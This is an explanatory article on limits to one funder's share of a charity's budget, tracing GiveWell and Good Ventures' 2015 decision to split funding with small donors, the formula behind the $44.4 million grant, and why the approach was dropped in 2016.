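# Limits on one funder's share of a charity's budget: Open Philanthropy, the GiveWell and Good Ventures split, and AI safety

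## What does it mean for a funder to limit its share of a charity's budget?

A budget-share limit is a funder's rule, or sometimes just its habit, of paying no more than some fraction of a charity's budget. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has often been reluctant to pay for most of a grantee's budget. Part of that reluctance dates to 2015, when a foundation that could have given more to a few global health charities left part of their funding to small donors.

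Suppose a charity needs $4 million for next year's plans. It is new and has no savings or regular supporters, so it must raise the full amount. A foundation likes the plans and could pay for all of them. Smaller donors will give a total of $1 million. How much the foundation pays depends on the rule it follows.

Under *filling*, the foundation waits until the other donors have given and then pays the rest of the charity's budget, which here is $3 million.

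*Splitting* means committing in advance to a fixed share, say half, and keeping to it whatever anyone else does. If a charity needs $4 million and other donors give $1 million, the foundation still pays only $2 million. The charity ends up with $3 million and has to drop or postpone a quarter of its plans.

With *matching*, the foundation gives a set amount for each dollar that other donors give. If other donors give $1 million and the foundation matches them one to one, it pays $1 million and the charity has only $2 million.

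A *50% budget-share limit* lets the foundation give any amount up to half of the charity's budget, so it still has to decide how much to give. It also has to decide which budget the limit applies to. If the limit applies to the planned budget, the foundation can give up to $2 million, the same sum as under splitting. If it applies to the money the charity actually raises, the foundation can give only $1 million, because the small donors have given $1 million and anything more would take the foundation's share above 50%.

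| Rule | Foundation pays | Charity receives | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | $3 million | $4 million | nothing |
| Splitting, at half | $2 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Matching, one for one | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 50% limit on the planned budget | up to $2 million | up to $3 million | $1 million or more |
| 50% limit on the money raised | up to $1 million | up to $2 million | $2 million or more |

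The table assumes that small donors give $1 million whatever the foundation does, which makes filling look better than it is. Donors who expect the foundation to cover any remaining gap may keep their money. This concern recurs throughout GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), in which the charity evaluator's staff compared filling, matching and splitting and chose splitting for that year. They called filling a "funging" approach, which can be confusing because GiveWell elsewhere uses the word for something that happens to a gift, not for a way of making grants.

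### Funding gaps and fair shares

A funding gap is the difference between the money a charity could use well in a given period and the money it expects to receive. Both amounts are estimates. GiveWell (2019) took the total that each of its recommended charities said it could use productively over three years, then subtracted the money the charity already had or would probably get.

A large funding gap shows only that a charity can absorb a lot of money. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households, had a gap of more than $450 million by GiveWell's estimate. Helen Keller International had a gap of $1.8 million for vitamin A supplements in Cameroon, but GiveWell ranked it far higher because it estimated that a dollar there did 17 times as much good as a dollar of cash transfers.

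The size of a charity's funding gap also depends on whose money is already counted. GiveWell's 2019 figures counted the grants it had just recommended to Open Philanthropy, so small donors saw only the gap left after those grants. Counting a charity's reserves can shrink the gap further. Deworm the World, a programme that treats children for intestinal worms, had a gap of $3.5 million on paper but enough in reserve to cover it.

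"Use well" can mean different things. The Centre for Effective Altruism is a charity that supports a movement of people trying to do the most good with their money and time. Its post *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) distinguishes a strict sense of "funding gap" from a relative one. In the strict sense, extra money achieves nothing once the charity's funding reaches some level X\*. If the charity has received X so far, its gap is X\* − X. The post suggests that probably nobody really believes in gaps of this sort.

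The relative sense assumes, more plausibly, that each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before. A donor should then stop when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. If f(x) is the good a charity does with x dollars, and p is the good a dollar does at the best alternative, then the right level of funding X\* satisfies f′(X\*) = p, and the gap is again X\* − X. If a better alternative turns up, p rises and the gap shrinks, even though nothing at the charity has changed.

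This affects any rule based on "half the gap". Suppose the foundation in the example thinks the last $1 million of the charity's plans is worse than the foundation's other options. It will see a gap of $3 million where the charity sees $4 million, so half the gap is $1.5 million by the foundation's estimate and $2 million by the charity's. They can agree on the rule and still differ by $500,000 on the grant. They are less likely to disagree when the value of extra money drops steeply at one point, for instance when the charity has reached everyone in the districts where it works, because a wide range of values of p then gives the same X\*.

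Splitting also requires someone to set a *fair share*, the part of a gap or budget that a funder thinks it should pay, given the other money available. GiveWell argued that a fair share leaves other donors' incentives unchanged only if the funder chooses it on principle, not by predicting what others will give. If the foundation had forecast $1 million from small donors and then announced that 75% was its fair share, it would in effect have been filling the gap they left. Choosing on principle still doesn't determine the number, and GiveWell admitted that the right long-term split was hard to name when it settled on 50% in 2015.

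### Funging and crowding out

Funging, from "fungibility", happens when one donor's gift leads another donor to give less, offsetting the gift. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) explains it with a wedding registry. If great-aunt Sally has already bought the toaster, the next guest will not buy a second one and will spend the money on something else.

Money that funging displaces is still available for other programmes. In an example that GiveWell gives its donors, a vitamin A programme needs $5 million, a somewhat less cost-effective malaria net programme needs $20 million, and GiveWell has $15 million to allocate. It would fully fund the vitamin programme and give the other $10 million to the net programme. If a donor then gives $50 directly to the vitamin programme, GiveWell can give that programme $50 less and the net programme $50 more, so the donation in effect pays for nets.

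Crowding out happens when a large funder's gift causes other donors to give less. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) treats crowding out and funging as the same thing. They do share a mechanism, but in arguments about large funders it matters who is responding to whom. A foundation that fills funding gaps risks both funging small donors, by cutting its grant after they give, and crowding them out, if they don't give because it already has.

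Either effect is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe what another funder would have done. GiveWell estimated how likely it was that the Global Fund or the President's Malaria Initiative, the two largest funders of malaria work, would pay for a programme of preventive malaria drugs if GiveWell did not. It put the chance at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. That difference is one important reason why it rated the programme at about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and about 11 times in Togo. When a reader asked where the percentages came from, a GiveWell staff member called them "necessarily subjective guesses". Such guesses can help move a programme a long way up or down the ranking, and GiveWell has sometimes checked them by looking back at what happened to programmes it turned down.

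A large gift can also encourage other donors to give, which GiveWell calls crowding in, or leverage. For example, if wedding guests have already bought six of the twelve place settings on a registry, the next guest may want to complete the set.

### A share of the gap and a share of the budget

The charity in the opening example had no other income, so its funding gap was the same as its budget, $4 million. For most charities the two differ, so "we pay half" can mean half of the gap or half of the budget.

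If a charity has a budget of $10 million and expects $6 million from its regular supporters, its gap is $4 million. A foundation that pays half of the gap gives $2 million, which is a fifth of the budget. A foundation that will pay up to half of the budget could give as much as $5 million, so its rule would allow it to fill the whole gap alone.

The budget-share limit becomes the stricter rule if most of the regular money comes from the foundation itself. Suppose the foundation already gives $5 million of the $6 million. Funding half of the remaining gap would add $2 million, bringing its total to $7 million of a $10 million plan, whereas a 50% budget-share limit would not let it give any more. Neither rule is stricter in general, because a gap share applies only to the money still missing, while a budget share limits how much the charity depends on one funder overall.

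GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation behind the 2015 decision, used 50% both as a share of a budget and as a share of a funding gap within a few months. In 2013, GiveWell had decided to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20% of its own operating budget. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) replaced this limit in August 2015 with 20% of the costs of its work on top charities and 50% of the costs of the Open Philanthropy Project, which was then part of GiveWell. The 50% that GiveWell recommended for its top charities that November was a share of their funding gaps and did not refer to the share of each charity's total budget that Good Ventures would pay.

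The limit on funding for GiveWell's own costs is also unusual because the recipient set it. The limit has lasted, and GiveWell (2017), a page last updated in December 2025, gives the cap on support from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving as 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses.

### Who advises and who pays

GiveWell came first, launched in 2007 by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld. It recommends charities with strong evidence behind them to large and small donors. Its "top charities" are a short list of these, mostly in global health.

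Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. The couple met GiveWell in 2011, when the foundation was new and they were looking for advice on how to give well. Tuna joined GiveWell's board that April, and in December she announced substantial grants from Good Ventures to GiveWell's top-rated charities. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, wrote that the two organisations planned to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. They remained separate, each with full authority over its own money, and would act independently where they could not agree.

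The team's joint project, GiveWell Labs, began in 2011 and looked for good uses of very large sums in any cause, without requiring strong evidence as GiveWell did. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, it became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, Open Philanthropy in late 2019 and Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Open Philanthropy's separation from GiveWell took effect on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the two groups used such different criteria that they would not have chosen to merge if they had first met that year. The separation was never complete. Tuna still sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's.

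As Karnofsky described it in 2017, the Open Philanthropy company employed staff who investigated charities and recommended grants, but it made no grants directly. The money generally came from Good Ventures or from a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts. People commonly say that Open Philanthropy "funded" a charity, which is harmless shorthand for most purposes. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* still describes its role for Good Ventures as "outsourced foundation staff".

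In 2015, before the separation, Good Ventures asked GiveWell to recommend how much to give the top charities and how to divide the money among them, according to the foundation's *Giving Now vs. Later*. GiveWell was also advising small donors, so it had to tell them what Good Ventures was likely to do, and tell Good Ventures what they were likely to do.

Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time it changed its name that November. It has also turned its programmes into funds that several donors can join. This makes one funder's share of a budget harder to define. A charity might receive money from three donors who all take Coefficient Giving's advice. No single donor would pay for most of its budget, but the charity would still depend on the judgement of one group of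 staff.

### Why AI safety organisations care

AI safety organisations do research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy was an early and large supporter of the field, and Coefficient Giving claims to have "jumpstarted" it. Many of these groups have one very large possible funder and few others. When Good Ventures limited its giving to GiveWell's top charities, many individual donors were already supporting them and could cover at least part of the rest. If an AI safety group's main funder covers only part of its budget, the group may have no other donors ready to cover the rest, and it has to cut its plans unless it finds some.

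## How did GiveWell and Good Ventures come to split funding with small donors in 2015?

In December 2014, a year before the split, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* described a problem that arises when two donors, Alice and Bob, like the same charity. Suppose the charity has a $1 million funding gap, and each donor would fill all of it if nobody else did. If Alice learns that Bob is going to fill the gap, she can give her million to her second choice instead. Bob would do the same if he learned that Alice was going to fill it. So each gains by keeping quiet and waiting for the other.

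GiveWell thought Alice and Bob should tell each other their plans and pay $500,000 each. Donors who expect to split the cost this way can be honest about their plans without having to pay the full amount.

In a comment on the post, Michelle Hutchinson doubted that an even split was ideal. If Alice and Bob trust each other's judgement and want similar things, it shouldn't matter who funds the charity. One of them can pay the full $1 million, and they can decide together where the other million will do the most good. GiveWell's answer makes more sense when they disagree about the second choice, because then whoever holds out longer can fund their own favourite.

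### Why Good Ventures announced its grants early

Good Ventures and GiveWell's other donors were in much the same position as Alice and Bob, except that there were thousands of other donors. Individuals do most of their giving in December. In 2014 GiveWell expected Good Ventures to give slightly more than all the other donors combined, so if the foundation had waited until January, it could probably have brought every top charity to exactly the total GiveWell wanted.

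Funging on that scale would have meant that individuals' choices had almost no effect. GiveWell worried that individuals would try to wait for Good Ventures to give first, and that they might give less or stop reporting their gifts.

Good Ventures had already considered and rejected this kind of waiting a year earlier. Its *Our Giving Season Plans* (2013) uses the example of Deworm the World, for which GiveWell had set a target of $2 million. If individuals gave $1.2 million, Good Ventures could add the remaining $800,000. But then another $1,000 from an individual would save Good Ventures $1,000 and leave the charity no better off. Good Ventures said this would make it uncomfortable. It decided instead to cover about 75% of the minimum that GiveWell wanted its recommended charities to raise, announced the grants at the start of December, and promised not to top them up later.

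GiveWell had advised Good Ventures to leave some of the funding to individual donors. According to GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities* (2013), it thought crowding them out would be harmful and expected Good Ventures to find better uses for its money in later years.

In 2014 the foundation again announced its grants early, giving the four top charities a total of $13.25 million. Another reason Good Ventures (2014) gave for not closing the funding gaps alone was that the charities needed to build a wide base of supporters.

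Although Good Ventures' grants were announced early, they still depended partly on individual giving, because the amounts in both years took account of a forecast of what individuals would give. GiveWell admitted that a gift to a charity in one year might change its forecast and lead Good Ventures to give that charity less in the next. It called the link "very indirect and rough", though the link is stronger if a funding gap stays open from one year to the next.

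### A compromise over one charity

In the same season, GiveWell faced the dilemma with a single donor. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) works with African governments to treat children for parasitic worms. SCI had told GiveWell that it would very probably use $3.8 million and might use another $4.5 million for more speculative work, for a total of $8.3 million. GiveWell's best guess was that SCI would spend about $6.3 million and put anything more into reserves, so it wanted SCI to receive no more than that.

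Then a private donor told GiveWell that he planned to give SCI $1 million. He relied on GiveWell's research but was more enthusiastic about SCI than GiveWell was, and he wanted SCI's total funding to get as close as possible to $8.3 million.

GiveWell's *Our updated top charities*, published that December, lists the other money SCI could count on: $3 million from Good Ventures, $1 million from sources unconnected with GiveWell, and $1 million in cash. The private donor's $1 million brought the total to $6 million. GiveWell could have kept its target at $6.3 million and asked its other donors for only the last $300,000. In that case, SCI would have received no more than it would have without the private donor's gift.

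If he had kept his plans to himself, GiveWell would have counted $5 million and asked other donors for $1.3 million. He could then have given his $1 million after the season ended, and SCI would have had $7.3 million. Telling GiveWell the truth could therefore have cost SCI, his favourite charity, $1 million.

GiveWell set the target at the midpoint, $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. In effect, half of his gift added to SCI's funds and half replaced money that GiveWell would otherwise have sought from other people.

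The numbers were approximate. A target of $6.8 million for SCI left $800,000 to raise, which GiveWell rounded up to $1 million because it preferred round figures. If individuals gave the full $1 million, SCI would end up with $7 million.

Another reader, David Barry, tried to turn the compromise into a general rule. He first averaged the two sides' preferred totals, $6.3 million and $8.3 million, weighting them by the $3.3 million GiveWell was directing and the donor's $1 million. The result was $6.77 million, very close to GiveWell's own compromise figure. But a donor could exploit this rule. If he claimed that SCI ought to have $25 million, his $1 million gift would raise the target by $4.35 million. Barry preferred to replace the donor's $8.3 million with $7.3 million, the most the donor could achieve by secretly adding his own money, which gave a target of $6.53 million. GiveWell's midpoint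 also used $7.3 million, so the donor could not have raised it by exaggerating how much SCI needed.

GiveWell discussed this gift at length and then settled it with the donor. It couldn't do that with everyone who used its research, because about 9,000 donors gave to its recommended charities in 2014.

### The budget and the benchmark

The funding gaps of the four top charities in GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) add up to $227.5 million, compared with the roughly $58 million GiveWell had counted a year earlier. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, had the largest gap at $98.2 million, followed by GiveDirectly at $84 million, SCI at $26.3 million and Deworm the World at $19 million. Part of the increase came from a new method, which also counted money a charity might need but probably wouldn't.

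Good Ventures could have given anything from nothing to more than $100 million, and it asked GiveWell to recommend an amount. Holden Karnofsky explained the recommendation in the November 2015 post on GiveWell's blog, starting with a yearly budget and a minimum standard for grants.

The budget was 5% of the money that Tuna and Moskovitz had available to give. They wanted to give away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes, so they would eventually have to spend faster. But the Open Philanthropy Project was still hiring staff and learning how to choose grants, and Karnofsky preferred to keep most of the money until it was better at choosing them. American law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% a year, so 5% was a low rate by the standards of large foundations, though the rule did not apply to most of the couple's money, which they still held personally. They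 could also expect their investments to return roughly 5% after inflation, so their capital would stay about the same size.

The minimum standard for a grant was that it do as much good per dollar as giving cash to someone extremely poor. Karnofsky believed that Good Ventures could give away very large amounts this way at any time in the next couple of decades, so a grant that did less good per dollar was hardly worth making.

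Karnofsky applied the standard to grants in rich countries by assuming that the value of money rises with the logarithm of income, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to a person's income. The average American's income was about 100 times what a GiveDirectly recipient consumed in a year, so a dollar was worth about 100 times as much to the recipient. A grant to help Americans would therefore have to produce benefits worth at least $100 for each dollar spent. He warned against taking such comparisons too literally, and he applied the standard less strictly to early grants in fields that his team was still exploring.

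GiveWell estimated that two of its top charities, the Against Malaria Foundation and Deworm the World, did about ten times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, and that a third, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, did about five times as much.

Good Ventures also had enough money to fill every funding gap at the four charities that year. Jamie Cassidy, who commented on GiveWell's announcement, put the couple's capital at more than $5 billion, which would make the year's budget at least $250 million. Karnofsky agreed that the budget did not limit the recommendation. Good Ventures' reasons for leaving some gaps open therefore concerned other donors and the future.

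### Filling, matching and splitting

Karnofsky's team wanted Good Ventures to give the top charities as much as possible and also wanted individuals to have a reason to keep supporting them. It considered three ways to do both.

Filling would have meant Good Ventures waiting until about February 2016 to see what individuals had given, then covering the rest. The charities would get all the money they could use well, and Good Ventures would spend no more than it had to, but individuals would have a growing reason to stop giving. Karnofsky expected that most of them wouldn't notice this unless someone told them. He rejected the idea anyway because he did not want GiveWell to offer something that appealed only to people who misunderstood it.

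Cassidy thought this worry was exaggerated, because if a gift to AMF saves Good Ventures money, the foundation will spend that money on something else, and a donor who trusts Good Ventures should be content with that. Karnofsky replied that many donors did not trust it that much. He called some of Good Ventures' other grants controversial and highly debatable, and several donors had told him they were uncomfortable with those grants. They gave to the top charities because the evidence was concrete and they could check it. This is the case in which Alice and Bob disagree about the second choice, so Hutchinson's friendlier solution, which requires them to agree, does not apply.

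Matching would have made individuals' gifts count for more, but it would also have let individuals decide how much Good Ventures gave and to which charities. GiveWell expected individuals to give about $15 million by the end of January 2016. A one-for-one match would have produced only $15 million from Good Ventures, less than GiveWell wanted for the most urgent gaps alone.

A match might also have sent the money to charities that GiveWell considered lower priorities. According to GiveWell's metrics report for 2015, donors other than Good Ventures gave $39.7 million to the recommended charities that year. Nearly half, $19.4 million, went to GiveDirectly, which GiveWell ranked last of its four top charities that November.

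Good Ventures had tried matching in 2013, when it offered up to $5 million for gifts to GiveDirectly to attract new donors. GiveDirectly raised enough to claim the full amount. GiveWell's staff had disagreed about the offer beforehand, and Hassenfeld was among those who advised against it, because he thought Good Ventures would find better uses for the $5 million later.

Splitting was the compromise, since it would not reward individuals for giving, as a match does, but would not cancel out their gifts either. The charities would still get much of the money they needed, with the most valuable work funded first. Karnofsky conceded that Good Ventures would not be giving the ideal amount.

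He also said he would have preferred to negotiate. Two large donors can usually explain their thinking to each other and agree on a fair division, but individual donors are too numerous and too busy to do this. That was only partly true in 2015, when eight donors who each gave at least $1 million supplied $21.3 million, more than half of the money from outside Good Ventures. GiveWell might have reached agreements with some of them, as it had with SCI's donor, although it may not have known in November what all of them intended.

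### How the formula gave $44.4 million

Karnofsky did not want Good Ventures to pay half of every funding gap. GiveWell had ranked separate gaps within each charity, because the first million dollars a charity receives can do far more good than the twentieth.

Some gaps were "capacity-relevant", meaning the money would help the charity develop as well as pay for its usual work. AMF, for instance, needed $6.5 million to distribute nets in a fifth country with a fifth partner, and GiveWell would learn from this whether AMF could expand. There were also "incentive" gaps, because GiveWell wanted each top charity to receive at least $1 million to encourage other charities to meet its criteria. The rest were "execution" gaps, which were for more of the charity's usual work. GiveWell divided these into three levels by how likely the charity was to need the money. A charity with level 1 covered had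 roughly an even chance of avoiding being held back by lack of funds over the next year. The chance was about 80% at level 2 and about 95% at level 3.

These were the nine highest-ranked gaps, in millions of dollars:

| Rank | Charity | Kind of gap | Size | Good Ventures' grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deworm the World | capacity-relevant | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 | AMF | capacity-relevant | 6.5 | 6.5 |
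| 1 | GiveDirectly | incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | SCI | incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | GiveDirectly | capacity-relevant | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | Deworm the World | execution, level 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | AMF | execution, level 1 | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| 3 | SCI | execution, level 1 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 3 | AMF | execution, level 2 | 24.0 | 0 |

Karnofsky called the capacity-relevant and incentive gaps "must-fund". Their total, X, is $24.9 million, the sum of the first five rows.

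Y is the total of all the gaps, including the must-fund gaps, that were clearly better than cash transfers and would also make excellent options for individual donors. Karnofsky counted $76.8 million for the first eight gaps in the table and $12 million for half of the ninth, so Y = $88.8 million.

Good Ventures would give whichever was greater, all of X or half of Y:

max(X, Y/2) = max($24.9 million, $44.4 million) = $44.4 million.

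If the must-fund gaps had come to $50 million and Y had stayed the same, Good Ventures would have given $50 million, because Karnofsky cared more about closing those gaps than about preserving other donors' incentives.

He gave two reasons for choosing half. It seemed a reasonable division between one wealthy donor with great confidence in the charities and all other donors combined. It was also plainly not a figure GiveWell had worked out from its forecast of individual giving. If Good Ventures had subtracted the $15 million GiveWell expected from individuals from Y, it would have paid $73.8 million, or 83%.

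GiveWell still had discretion after choosing 50%, because someone had to decide which gaps to count in Y. Karnofsky did not explain why he counted half of the ninth gap. He also left out another $64.6 million of gaps at AMF, SCI and Deworm the World. If he had included them, half of Y would have been $76.7 million. There were grounds for leaving them out, since the charities were less likely to need most of this money, but the choice affected the grant at least as much as a modest change in the percentage would have.

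Readers also disputed the formula itself. Karnofsky had written that Good Ventures should pay for all of the must-fund gaps and half of the other gaps above the benchmark. Cassidy and another reader, Martin Randall, took this to mean X + (Y − X)/2, which comes to $56.85 million. Under the formula Karnofsky used, Good Ventures had $19.5 million left after paying for the must-fund gaps, which was only 31% of the other $63.9 million in Y.

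Karnofsky answered that the must-fund gaps were part of the same pool as the other gaps, and that in the long run he wanted individuals to cover half of the whole pool. Cassidy's formula could also leave individuals too little to fund. Karnofsky's answer makes the formula consistent, but it doesn't match the plainer description in his post.

GiveWell then had to divide the total among the charities. It could apply the 50% to each charity separately, or fill the highest-ranked gaps first and work down the list until the money ran out. Karnofsky found that the two methods would give fairly similar results that year and chose the second.

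The four gaps at rank 1 took $16.1 million, leaving $28.3 million for the three at rank 2. GiveWell gave equally ranked gaps the same amount until one was full, so each of the three first received $3.2 million, which closed Deworm the World's gap. GiveDirectly and AMF then received another $5.6 million each, which closed GiveDirectly's. The last $7.5 million went to AMF.

Good Ventures (2015) accepted the recommendation. It gave $22.8 million to AMF, $10.8 million to Deworm the World, $9.8 million to GiveDirectly and $1 million to SCI, plus $250,000 to each of four other charities that GiveWell considered promising. The grants covered 57% of Deworm the World's total funding gap, but 23% of AMF's and 4% of SCI's. Across the four top charities, Good Ventures covered about a fifth of the $227.5 million gap.

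GiveWell told individuals to give to AMF, which still needed $27.5 million to close its level 1 gap. GiveWell did not expect their donations to total that much.

### Why Good Ventures did not pay for everything

Karnofsky's main objection to Good Ventures fully funding the top charities was that GiveWell would then have nothing at these charities to recommend to anyone else. In the short run, the charities might lose the tens of millions of dollars that he expected individuals to give them that year. He thought the long-run loss could be much greater, because individual giving to them could grow a great deal. If Good Ventures became known for fully funding everything it liked, other donors might also learn to avoid the causes it supported.

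Cassidy called the unfilled gaps "a terrible waste". In his view, only a few of GiveWell's donors would ever think about these incentives, and those few would mostly want the gaps closed. GiveWell had found gaps worth about $190 million, by Cassidy's count, and Good Ventures was paying for only a quarter of them when it could easily pay for all. The split might even put people off, since a donor might reasonably ask why he should give to something the foundation had turned down.

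Karnofsky replied that Good Ventures would spend the money later, on the best opportunities it could find then. His best guess was that current opportunities were better, but he held this view very tentatively and thought little would be lost by waiting. Cassidy accepted that this was the critical point, and that Karnofsky's conclusion was sensible if a dollar saved was worth nearly as much as a dollar spent on nets in 2015. But he suspected that a saved dollar was worth less, because he expected more donors to compete for the best opportunities in future.

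They also disagreed about how individual donors would behave, and neither presented much evidence. Cassidy predicted other donors' behaviour from his own. Karnofsky said that GiveWell had a decent amount of evidence that individuals would mind subsidising Good Ventures' other grants, but he did not present it. When Michael Dickens, another reader, suggested trying different approaches in different years or with different charities, Karnofsky saw little to gain, because his concerns were about the long term and he would not drop them over one or two years of data. He had a fair point about slow effects, but this left GiveWell with no plan for finding out whether he was right.

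### An economist's opinion

One commenter on the November post asked whether GiveWell had consulted any economists. Karnofsky said it hadn't yet but probably would in the coming year. In May 2016 he spoke to S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. GiveWell's notes of the discussion are in *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016).

Ali had not heard of splitting before. He said economists who study fundraising tend to look at what fundraisers already do, which is mostly matching. But he thought splitting was defensible. GiveWell moves first and individuals respond, which is easier than everyone choosing at once without knowing what the others will do. Individuals also learn from the announcement how much is left for them to raise, a target that a match doesn't give them.

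Ali shared Karnofsky's worry about filling. He thought it might cause no trouble for a couple of years, but that donors would eventually realise their gifts made no difference. He compared this to laboratory games, where players often take time to adjust to new incentives but gradually move towards the behaviour that theory predicts. If donors behave the same way, GiveWell could learn very little from a short trial of filling, even if it looked successful.

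Ali's own account of why people give shows that the comparison has a limit. Some donors care only about the results of a gift, and filling should discourage them once they understand it. But a large literature describes donors who enjoy the act of giving, which economists call a "warm glow", and others give partly so that people will think well of them. These donors might keep giving even if Good Ventures cancelled out every dollar.

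Ali also described a rule of thumb for people who share a goal but can't communicate, which is that each of n people does 1/n of the work. If Good Ventures counts as one party and everyone else as another, the rule gives Good Ventures half, the share GiveWell had chosen. Counting the eight largest donors of 2015 separately would give a much smaller share, so the result depends on how donors are grouped.

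The notes also describe a mixture of splitting and filling. Good Ventures would first pay half of each charity's gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then pay part of what remained. For example, if a charity had a $10 million gap, Good Ventures might give $5 million and individuals $2 million, leaving $3 million. If Good Ventures then paid half of the remainder, the charity would end up with $8.5 million, compared with $7 million under splitting alone.

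Another version would guarantee each charity at least 80% of its gap. In the same example, Good Ventures would add $1 million at the end to bring the total to $8 million. But any gift from individuals that still left the charity below $8 million would reduce that last payment by the same amount. This mixed approach leaves less work unfunded than splitting does, but it brings back some of the problem that splitting was meant to avoid.

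Ali's approval was an informed first reaction to a new idea. When he reviewed the notes, he added that he knew of no research on the coordination problem GiveWell faced and that the problem might be worth studying. Karnofsky had described the split as far from fully satisfying and promised to reconsider it within a year. Later in 2016, Good Ventures stopped tying its grants to the size of the charities' funding gaps.

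## Why was the split dropped in 2016, and what did its critics argue?

Good Ventures used the split to set its grant for only one giving season. *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) recommended $50 million for GiveWell's top charities that December without using the 50% formula. Karnofsky had changed his mind about what Good Ventures could do with the money if it waited.

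He put the choice in terms of the "last dollar", the least valuable grant Good Ventures expects to make before its money runs out. Its founders plan to give away the vast majority of their wealth, so a dollar they hold back today goes to their final grants. A grant is worth making now if it does more good than those final grants would.

In 2015 Karnofsky had used cash transfers as a stand-in for how much good Good Ventures' last dollar would do. By late 2016 GiveWell estimated that its top charities, apart from GiveDirectly, did three to seven times as much good as cash, and he suspected even this was too high. On the old reasoning, Good Ventures should still have given them as much as its budget allowed. But he now thought the last dollar might do far more good than a cash transfer.

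### Four one-in-ten chances

Karnofsky named four ways Good Ventures might later find billions of dollars' worth of better grants. It might decide that future generations matter so much that scientific research, better policy or preventing global catastrophes should come first. It might give much more weight to the suffering of farm animals. A cause it already supported, such as reducing the risks of advanced AI or preparing for pandemics, might become able to use far more money. Or it might find an opportunity that nobody had thought of.

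To illustrate, he gave each possibility an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to the top charities. The chance that at least one of them comes true is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 1 − 0.656 = 0.344, or about 34%.

A saved dollar therefore has an expected value at least 1.72 times (0.344 × 5) that of a dollar given to the top charities, even if the saved dollar does no good in the other 66% of cases. If it funds cash transfers a fifth as good as the top charities in those cases, the figure rises to 1.85.

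The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each chance were 5%, the first figure would fall from 1.72 to 0.93, slightly worse than giving now. The result also depends on the four possibilities being independent. Someone who decides that future generations matter enormously will probably also value work on AI and pandemics more highly, so those two possibilities are likely to come true together. In the extreme case where all four are either true or false together, the chance that any is true is only 10%, and the first figure is 0.5.

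Karnofsky described the calculation as "one very rough way" of thinking about the question and called his conclusion a "very tentative, unstable guess". His view had changed partly through experience. Open Philanthropy expected to finish investigating more than $100 million of grants in 2016, compared with under $20 million the year before, so he found it easier to imagine giving away billions well. He attributed most of the change to further reflection and discussion, especially input from Nick Beckstead and Carl Shulman. GiveWell's estimates for its charities had also fallen since 2015, but he did not list that among his reasons.

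### Why the grant stayed at $50 million

On its own, the new view implied giving the top charities as little as possible. But $50 million was slightly more than the $44.4 million the formula had produced a year earlier.

Karnofsky did not want to cut the grant sharply based on a guess he might soon reverse. The difference between giving the charities as much as possible and as little as possible could exceed $100 million a year. If Good Ventures switched between the two each time he changed his mind, neither the charities nor their other donors could plan. He proposed to review the amounts about once a year and keep them fixed in between. If he wanted to cut funding for a cause, Good Ventures would first hold its giving steady for a while and then reduce it on a schedule.

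He also wanted some of the money to go to work that most people would recognise as charity. The case for Open Philanthropy's more unusual grants rested on premises he was unsure of, and he worried that he might be badly wrong in a way that no probability estimate would capture. His reasons were also partly moral. If he were giving away billions himself, he would not feel he had behaved well by giving nothing, or a trivial sum, to proven ways of helping poor people in order to save more for speculative projects.

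Open Philanthropy also had a general policy of backing several causes at once, because each might be the best one under a different worldview. Karnofsky thought most of the arguments for this policy did not apply to the top charities, or justified only the first $10–20 million. He therefore based at least $30 million of the grant on caution about sudden cuts and on his wish to keep some conventional giving. Good Ventures was still under its yearly budget, so it could give this money without giving up other grants. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell recommended the same amount for similar reasons.

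Open Philanthropy kept splitting as its default for the hardest cases of coordinating with other donors. Karnofsky still did not want a reputation for closing every good charity's funding gap, but this concern no longer affected how much the top charities received. GiveWell later added a note to its 2015 announcement to explain that Good Ventures now gave from a budget it set with Open Philanthropy, based on the foundation's total giving and priorities.

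### Pay in full or stop

Ben Hoffman, who had worked with GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, criticised the split in a series of posts called *GiveWell*. In early 2017 he published a summary, *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, which also took account of Karnofsky's update. Karnofsky replied publicly, but only on behalf of Open Philanthropy. He left Hoffman's suggestions for GiveWell to its staff, who do not seem to have published a direct reply.

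Hoffman's central argument was that Good Ventures should either fund everything the top charities could use well or give them nothing, depending on whether its money would do more good at those charities now or if the foundation spent it later. Karnofsky's best guess in 2015 was that the current opportunities were better, and Hoffman argued that by this estimate Good Ventures should have funded the charities in full.

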